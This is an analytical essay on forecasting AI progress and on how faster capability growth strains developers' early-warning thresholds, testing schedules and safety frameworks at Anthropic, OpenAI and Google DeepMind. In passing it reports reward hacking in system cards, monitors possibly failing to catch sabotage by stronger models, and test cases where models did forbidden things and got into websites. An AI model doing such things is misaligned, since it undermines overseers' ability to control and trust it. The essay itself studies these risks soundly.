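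With more than seven months of 2026 left, the frontier time horizon was 18 minutes short of the median that FRI's panel had forecast for December. At one doubling every four months, it would close that gap in about two weeks. This assumes a time horizon of 3.1 hours for the frontier model, a figure that Malo and colleagues also give. Todd and Naam use four hours, which would mean the frontier had already passed the panel's median. The forecast may never be scored exactly, because METR no longer actively updates the series the panel was forecasting, and its November tests include many new tasks.

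People close to the measurements had the same trouble. Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and within weeks she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### Forecasts about the world

Models can reach a test score by the predicted date and still lack the ability the test was meant to measure. Forecasts of real-world events therefore need a separate record, which is shorter and harder to judge.

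From December 2024 to February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI would match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this only after 2030. FRI and the non-profit SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did about as well as such a team. The median specialist had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI had this ability. Anyone who relied on the 2030 date would have kept using the 0.3% estimate for years after the 1.5% estimate applied.

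But the comparison used written questions about experiments. The specialists badly misjudged the test result, but a novice with o3 may not be able to do what a top virologist does at a laboratory bench. A forecaster who expected that ability after 2030 might still turn out to be right.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion that *AI 2027* predicted. Participants in the AI 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about a factor of two. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The speedup that AI gave to software research was also behind the scenario, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Since the error was mainly in the starting point, it is little evidence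 about the rate of growth.

To combine such results, Lifland and Kokotajlo express each one as a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, and by July newer data had raised this to about 75%. The estimate depends substantially on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, whereas the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which are less favorable to their scenario.

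A forecast is also hard to grade when its published graph doesn't match the model behind it. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. It is therefore fair to grade the model as on time and the published forecast, which was all most readers had seen, as about 50% too fast.

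*AI 2027* placed the change from fully automated coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those months by the pace gives late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65%, and about August 2027 to December 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted range in February was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. All these dates depend on 2025 being a good guide to the following years, but METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic, which calls that into question.

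They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. In the scenario, personal assistants could order a meal but struggled to win regular users, while coding agents changed programmers' work with less public attention. Both are fair descriptions of 2025. But a description is easier to satisfy than a numerical forecast, and the people who made the predictions also judged whether they came true.

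The dates forecast for general AI have not yet arrived, so only changes in the forecasts can be compared. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025, forecasts on public platforms such as Metaculus had moved from about 50 years away to about five, or roughly 2030. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was October 2032, about two years later, while benchmark scores had kept rising. Part of the reason may be how the question defines general AI. Besides passing written tests, the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car using robotic hardware, and a forecaster can be very impressed by coding agents without expecting that soon.

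### Trends that later models outran

Extending a measured trend requires less judgement than imagining a future ability, but it has not clearly produced better forecasts. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. A few months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. By May 2026 two newer models had outperformed both trends.

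Revising the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months brings forecasts for longer tasks much closer. If models can do one-hour tasks today, tasks that take a 40-hour working week are 5.3 doublings away. That is about three and a half years at the first rate and just over two at the second, so someone who had planned around the first estimate lost nearly a year and a half of expected preparation time when the second came out. Two strong models showed that progress could exceed even the faster trend, but two are too few to tell whether the doubling time had shortened again or progress had jumped ahead once.

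Malo and colleagues checked METR's time horizons more systematically. They fitted a trend only to frontier models released before February 2025, when coding agents became widely available, and compared it with later models. All eight later models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.85 doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time METR originally reported.

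They caution that the choice of models, changes in the mix of tasks and measurement problems may have contributed. If anything, Fithian's analysis makes the result more striking, because the earlier models had already passed through the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so one would have expected horizon growth to slow afterwards.

The backtest also gives a rough idea of how much to trust new extrapolations. From the trend since 2023, Malo and colleagues project a 50% horizon of one working week around December 2026 and one working month around September 2027, with a range of April 2027 to February 2028 for the one-month horizon. The range reflects only uncertainty about which models are in the sample. At the recent doubling time, an error as large as the previous one and in the same direction would bring the one-month horizon forward by nearly eight months, to early 2027, before the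 range begins. This suggests that the range is too narrow, though the next error could be in the other direction.

### What people expected of AI-driven acceleration

The largest recent surprise was how much AI progress sped up. Ryan Greenblatt, who had estimated how a given uplift for researchers would translate into faster progress, expected progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, so the extra progress Greenblatt expected was between a sixth and a third of what METR measured. thezvi adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

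In April, Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, though he called these guesses unstable. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that after METR's assessment Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong, and that he now regards the assessment as a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. His colleague Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

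The AI Futures Project changed its dates even more. In mid-August Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, though they felt somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. By 10 November the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and its members gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also tried to find out why their model had given the acceleration so little probability, but reached no strong conclusion. Changing the dates before explaining the error is reasonable if the new evidence is good, but the same fault may still be in the model.

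thezvi found the surprise itself surprising. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speedup of at least 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress inside their companies. In his view, many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to take such statements seriously. He has a point about the system card, which was public. But discounting a company's claims about its own progress is often sensible, and an outside check that agrees with them is new information.

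Greenblatt's forecast looks considerably better under another interpretation of the data. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord treats Mythos Preview as a one-off gain from a larger training run and finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the share METR estimates for the acceleration it measured, then AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores are only the part left public. The economist Karthik Tadepalli reanalysed public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Estimates of the forecasting error therefore still depend partly on evidence that few people can see.

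Not everyone revised as far. Mother Jones found that even among those who worry most about AI takeover, the prevailing view was that such extreme risks were probably a few years away rather than a few months. Christiano, an outlier, thought there was a reasonable chance that within six months a catastrophe would kill very many people or a government would be overthrown. That forecast can be checked soon, though a "reasonable chance" is too vague to score if nothing happens.

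### AI systems as forecasters

AI models might forecast better than humans, whose record is uneven, because they have been trained on far more of the relevant research than any person has read. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on CUSP, a collection of questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight disciplines. The main results cover advances published after each model's training data ended.

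The models were good at choosing the approach that would succeed. GPT-5.4, the best at this, picked the right one of four possible methods 79% of the time. The models did far worse at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. No model got more than 53% of these questions right, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When the models had to propose a method without a list of options, their proposals were often plausible but seldom close to what the researchers did.

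The models also tended to date advances too late. GPT-5.4's dates were too late by nine and a half months on average, and those from GPT-4o, a much older model, by almost three years. For example, GPT-5.4 dated a particular finding about opioid drugs to November 2029, but researchers published it in December 2025. Letting models search for earlier research improved their forecasts but did not remove the errors.

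These results are less damning than they look. Every advance in the test had happened by March 2026, so a model whose training data ended in August 2025 could guess at most about seven months too early without naming a date it knew had passed, but it could guess any number of years too late. The advances were also chosen because they had already occurred, which would make even a well-calibrated forecaster's dates look too late. This may be why LLaMA 3.3 gave the most accurate dates despite being the weakest model at choosing methods, since it tended to name earlier ones.

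Another problem is that many of the yes-or-no questions describe either a real finding or a slightly altered version of it, so they partly test whether a model can tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on these questions when they covered advances from before its cutoff, which it might have read about. Wu and colleagues show that skill at scientific reasoning does not guarantee good forecasts. But their questions concern individual findings, so the results are much weaker evidence of how well a model could judge whether a capability trend will continue.

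### Why experts still differ by decades

After METR's assessment, Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The forecasts are twenty years apart partly because they concern different events, since an AI could surpass human AI researchers long before it could surpass nurses or plumbers. The researchers also answered the survey before the models that impressed Lifland existed.

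The survey answers weren't very stable either. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before, and the median for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier, moving from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues find that different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Many respondents probably don't have a date in mind until someone asks, so a precise median year suggests more agreement and thought than there is.

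Forecasts based on the same data can differ by years depending on how reliable a system must be. Malo and colleagues project a one-month horizon at 80% success for September 2028, a year later than at 50%. On the slower trend since 2019, the 80% date is August 2030. The projected dates for a horizon of one working year at 80% range from January 2030 to August 2032. An expert who thinks that a system must succeed 99% of the time before it can replace anyone will expect a much later date than any of these, even if they accept all the same measurements.

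Experts also give different weight to benchmarks. In April, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult programming tasks that are easy to check and need little originality. Naam calculated a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success for real research tasks at OpenAI. Both could be right, even though a working year is 7,500 times as long as 16 minutes, because they concern different tasks and success rates. Which figure is the better guide to the coming years depends on whether progress on checkable tasks is enough to speed up AI research, as would favor Greenblatt's, or messy work holds everything else back, as would favor Naam's. Naam thinks the best-known forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, but still calls forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

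Better definitions would therefore not produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. METR (2025) tried to locate such disagreements in a pilot survey with FRI, which asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much acceleration and social change would follow from each of several hypothetical results. Eighteen participants are too few to represent expert opinion, but the design is useful because it separates disagreements about whether a result will occur, which later tests can resolve, from disagreements about its consequences, which another benchmark won't resolve.

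## What steep growth changes in a risk assessment

Developers can't wait for experts to agree on when dangerous abilities will arrive before deciding how to protect their next models, so several have tied these decisions to what a model can do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these promises if-then commitments. If a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have particular protections in place and will delay the model until it does, if necessary. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar.

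A developer that plans to act when a model reaches a capability threshold of this kind still needs a forecast, because some protections take a long time to build. Karnofsky's examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably and keeping its weights safe from well-funded thieves. A developer that starts on these only when a model reaches the threshold will finish too late, so it needs an early-warning level, a lower level of ability at which the work begins.

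Companies have found early warnings harder to specify than thresholds. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define both the thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations" for the next level of risk before training a model at the level below it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, a model at the lower of these two levels. By then its policy had general thresholds for the next level, but not the detailed warning signs.

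### How far below the threshold the warning must be

Suppose a developer tests its best model at regular intervals. In the worst case, capability passes the early-warning level the day after a test and nobody notices until the next one. Only then does the developer start installing safeguards, and capability keeps rising while it works. The early-warning level therefore has to sit below the threshold by at least

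margin = slope × (testing interval + installation time) + measurement error.

Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 AECI points a year. If a developer tests every three months and needs another three months to install safeguards, capability rises 6.8 points in those six months at that rate, so the margin has to be 6.8 points before any allowance for error. If the slope doubles, the margin has to be 13.6 points, which was a full year of progress on the old trend. Allowing for a 2-point error in the score raises the two margins to 8.8 and 15.6 points.

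A developer that has already fixed its margin can respond to a steeper slope by testing more often, but this stops working quite quickly. Rearranging the formula gives

testing interval = (margin − error) / slope − installation time.

If the margin is 10 points, the error is 2 points and installation takes three months, testing every four months is enough at the old slope. At twice that slope, the developer has to test about every two weeks. At 32 points a year, the interval falls to zero and no testing schedule gives enough warning. METR thought Anthropic's pace might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and three times would be about 41 points a year.

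The formula also assumes that capability rises steadily. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend, so a developer that wanted room for one more surprise of that size would need a margin of 12.6 points even at the old slope. But if the slope stayed at 13.6, a developer with a margin of 13.6 points would have its safeguards ready six to nine months before it needed them. Customers would lose out during that time if the safeguards restricted what they could do.

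The location of the threshold is probably the weakest input. Developers define thresholds in words, and nobody knows which index score corresponds to, for example, significant help for an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon. The error term has to include this uncertainty, which could easily be larger than everything else in the formula. Installation time can be just as hard to estimate. Karnofsky notes that reliable refusal is an open research problem with no guaranteed date for a solution. If a safeguard takes two years to install, the slope term alone is 27 points at the old pace and 54 at the doubled pace.

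It also matters whether a risk assessment is timed to internal use or to public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic was worried enough to run a 24-hour review first, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. A test timed to the public release would have come too late for a danger that begins inside the company.

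### When a model passes all the tests

Most early-warning tests work by ruling an ability out. A model that can't answer questions about pathogens can't guide anyone through making a weapon, so evaluators can rule out the harder task when a model fails an easy test. They learn very little about the harder task when a model passes, and as models improve, they pass every test.

Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model that had it would pass their test 99% of the time, and one that lacked it would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 0.1%. A few generations later, models that lack the ability pass 90% of the time because they have become better at everything in the test. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to 11%.

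Karnofsky proposes designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. A limit eval for weapons might require a model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause harm outside the test, but the developer would have no practical way to find out. He thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability and put the protections in place.

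Tests of automated AI research neared saturation early, so the argument became about how far to trust a survey. A commenter quoted in *wunan's shortform* noted that one of Anthropic's system cards described all of its AI research tests as close to saturation. The card also gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 among the heaviest users, and the commenter saw little in it to rule out an imminent acceleration. Another participant didn't believe the uplift figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. Both reactions seem reasonable to me.

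The Mythos Preview card shows what an assessment looks like at that stage. Anthropic still reports task-based tests of AI research, with a note on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring. It also reports a survey of its staff, three excerpts that illustrate where the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers, the trend on its capability index and the results of outside testers. It concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document of that name, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August, and that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

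METR examined this kind of argument in May 2026, when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this, because the staff survey was too small, poorly framed, and too coarse in its answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

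A small survey can establish little. If twenty employees answer and none thinks the model could replace a researcher, up to 14% of their colleagues might still think so, at the usual 95% confidence level. The respondents could also all be wrong, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because better evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any important field. This evidence is fairly good, but much of it became available only after the release. It can confirm that a past decision was safe but can't help with the next one, and it goes out of date sooner when models improve faster.

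### The pace as a threshold

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument in the February report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. A company's research could become much faster while its researchers still did the hardest parts themselves. Detecting this requires measuring the company's research speed as well as the model's skills.

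Speed also matters because every other protection takes time, so a faster pace leaves less time to prepare for any risk from AI. In its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI warned that a burst of self-improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. By spring 2025, Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher or caused too much acceleration, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

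The version that took effect in July 2026 is more exact. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic can reach the threshold for automated research in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to double its pace, making as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling. It must also be plausible that AI doing research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

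The pace of progress can show that Claude is unlikely to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers, which the task tests can no longer do. If Claude could replace them, the company could run thousands of copies at once, and progress would probably be far more than twice as fast. So if the pace has not doubled, Claude probably can't replace them. The pace also has no maximum, so this test won't saturate unless the index used to measure it does.

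But the inference depends on how much research labour speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need to be forty times as productive to double its pace of progress. If that is right, and the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, AI could make every researcher in the company ten times as productive and raise the pace to only about 1.5 times its current rate, which would not trigger the threshold.

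The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR's estimate of 1.9 is the ratio of the past year's pace to the average before October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest extended progress without much AI help was 15% faster than that average, the ratio measured against it would be 1.65.

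The main objection to using a slope is that it detects a change late. Suppose the pace doubles overnight on 1 October. Progress over the previous twelve months will be 1.25 times the normal amount in January and 1.5 times in April, and won't reach double until the following October. By then capability will have risen 27 points in a year instead of 13.6. The models that reveal the change also come from research done months earlier, which adds to the delay.

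According to thezvi, estimates of Anthropic's speedup rose from at least 1.5 to 1.9 within six weeks in autumn 2026. The pace presumably didn't change that much in so short a time. The estimates seem to have risen because each included newer models, which came from further into the acceleration.

The words "or expect" are meant to deal with this delay by letting Anthropic act on a forecast before a full year of results has come in. But outsiders can check an observed slope much more easily than an expectation.

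### How Anthropic came to meet it

Anthropic's public position changed several times during 2026, partly because the company was preparing to sell shares and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared successive versions of the share-offering document.

| Date | What Anthropic stated about the threshold |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview does not cross it |
| 14 August | AI makes research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
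| 26 October | Anthropic might recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | That had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met it |

The last two rows are compatible because the card of 9 November concerns one model, whereas Anthropic based its determination of 10 November on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's website.

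In its November review of the August risk report, METR had already come close to this conclusion about earlier models. It agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers who worked on the question, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. But on 6 November, Cotra compared METR's findings for October with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

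A low risk is consistent with a crossed threshold, because the threshold is an early warning that a developer should reach while the danger is still small. But there was little notice before the threshold was met. Eight days passed between "may imminently meet" and "met", and less than three months between "less than a factor of 2" and "met". The margin formula earlier in this section assumed six months.

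For this point, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and for misconduct by insiders, whether human or AI. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, which check whether a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It wants its own testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the outside participants in its established bounty programmes combined. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned to have the measures against theft and the internal monitoring in place by the time it reached the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

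The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. So reaching the threshold triggers a good deal of work inside the company but does not by itself stop the next training run. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic wrote in its 2 November filing that it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It was considering changing its policy to keep humans in control of that process.

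According to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that each new model would get six extra weeks before a later stage of training. The rule runs until January, when Anthropic will decide whether to extend it. The company has also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. If a doubled pace cuts six months of warning to three, six weeks restores half of what was lost, but only if capability stands still during the delay. If researchers keep improving their methods in that time, the next model will be stronger when it arrives.

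### OpenAI's two cyber classifications

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models by level of danger in each field. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI first used the High rating in July 2025, for the biological and chemical risks of ChatGPT Agent. It applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. On one difficult biology test, the model answered four out of ten questions correctly, compared with an earlier model's average of 1.5. The rating led to closer automatic scrutiny of every prompt about biology.

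On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It monitored use of the model automatically and limited the most advanced cyber functions to vetted users. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported at the time. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, it began the release with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers the full abilities.

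OpenAI took almost seven months to go from the first classification to the second, and six months to go from High to "cannot rule out" Critical. That is about as long as the whole warning period in the margin example. OpenAI also needed the Critical safeguards before release, because they apply during development. A lab that starts strengthening its internal controls only when it can no longer rule out the Critical level is already late by the standard of its own framework, and pausing the work is then sensible.

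The seven months don't measure how fast the underlying ability grew. Each step began when OpenAI lost confidence that the model was safe, which may have happened earlier in one case than in the other. If GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have High ability in February, the two abilities arrived less than seven months apart. If Astra's rating is also cautious, they may be further apart.

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The model's system card states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that the company still leaves cyber risks out of the main dangers it assesses. He understands the reason, that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the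 company has to deal with these risks in practice. Anthropic's judgement worked well here, but a margin is only useful for an ability that has a threshold, and there was none for cyber ability.

### What the plans assume about continuity

A safety margin of any size works only if capability passes through the levels within it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind list "approximate continuity" among the assumptions behind their safety plan. They assume that general capabilities won't jump sharply when developers make small increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort. They don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI that does research could increase those inputs very quickly.

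If capability grows gradually, developers can test a safeguard on this year's model and fix its failures before next year's model makes them dangerous. They can also postpone work on problems that only much stronger systems would cause. If capability can jump, a model may be below the early-warning level before one training run and above the threshold after it. A monitoring system that caught every act of sabotage by the old model might catch none by the new one, and the problems that researchers had postponed would all arise at once.

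Mythos Preview departed from Anthropic's trend over calendar time but fits the DeepMind assumption fairly well. It was probably about five times as large as its predecessor, and a big change in inputs ought to produce a big change in ability. The wider dispute over abrupt progress remains open. The assumption covers only general capability, so a narrow ability, such as completing a particular network attack, can still appear between one model and the next.

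If progress is continuous in inputs, developers should schedule tests by inputs too. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold a year, a sixfold increase takes about eight months. If effective compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same rule would require tests every four months. But effective compute includes better methods, and a developer often can't tell how much a new method adds until it has trained a model with it. Tests scheduled by inputs can therefore also come too late, particularly when most of the speedup comes from methods, as METR found at Anthropic.

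### Why the slope may be a poor guide to harm

All of this treats a rising index as a rising danger, and many people doubt that the connection is close. Someone has to have access to a model before they can misuse it, the model has to work outside a test, and whoever is under attack has to fail to stop it. Very roughly,

successful attacks = people with access × attempts per person × success rate × share that defenders miss.

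A steeper capability curve directly affects only the success rate of attacks. Suppose a new model doubles that rate, but its developer gives it to one in a hundred of the people who could use the old one. If the chosen users are as likely to be attackers as the rest, the new model will be used in a fiftieth as many successful attacks as the old one. Anthropic similarly limited access to Mythos Preview to partner organisations that maintain important software and could use the model to repair flaws.

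Defenders also adapt. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, partly using the same kind of AI. This could greatly reduce the danger before losses became very large. He therefore leaves such abilities off his list of thresholds and keeps those that could do enormous damage even after people respond.

Success rates outside the laboratory may lag behind benchmark scores. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use, and that people need time to fit AI into their work. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks supports this, as does METR's caveat that the acceleration may not extend to messy work.

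I find this a persuasive argument against inferring a level of harm from an index, since an extra ten points could mean much more danger or almost none, depending on who has the model and what defenses they face. I find it less persuasive as a reason to ignore the slope. Restricted access protects people only until a developer with fewer restrictions catches up, and Dima reports that Anthropic puts its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to twelve months. If defenders need a year to repair their systems, a six-month lead is too short, and faster progress among the followers would shorten it further. Low reliability also offers limited protection, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

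Limits on access are least effective against automated AI research, because the developer has its own strongest model before anyone else, uses it on real systems, and has a strong incentive to adopt it quickly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Dima reports that since July OpenAI, Google and Meta have all described tests in which models did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some of those models reached the internet and got into websites. None of these cases has had major consequences so far, which supports the sceptics. But they happened during testing, where restrictions on customers' access make no difference.
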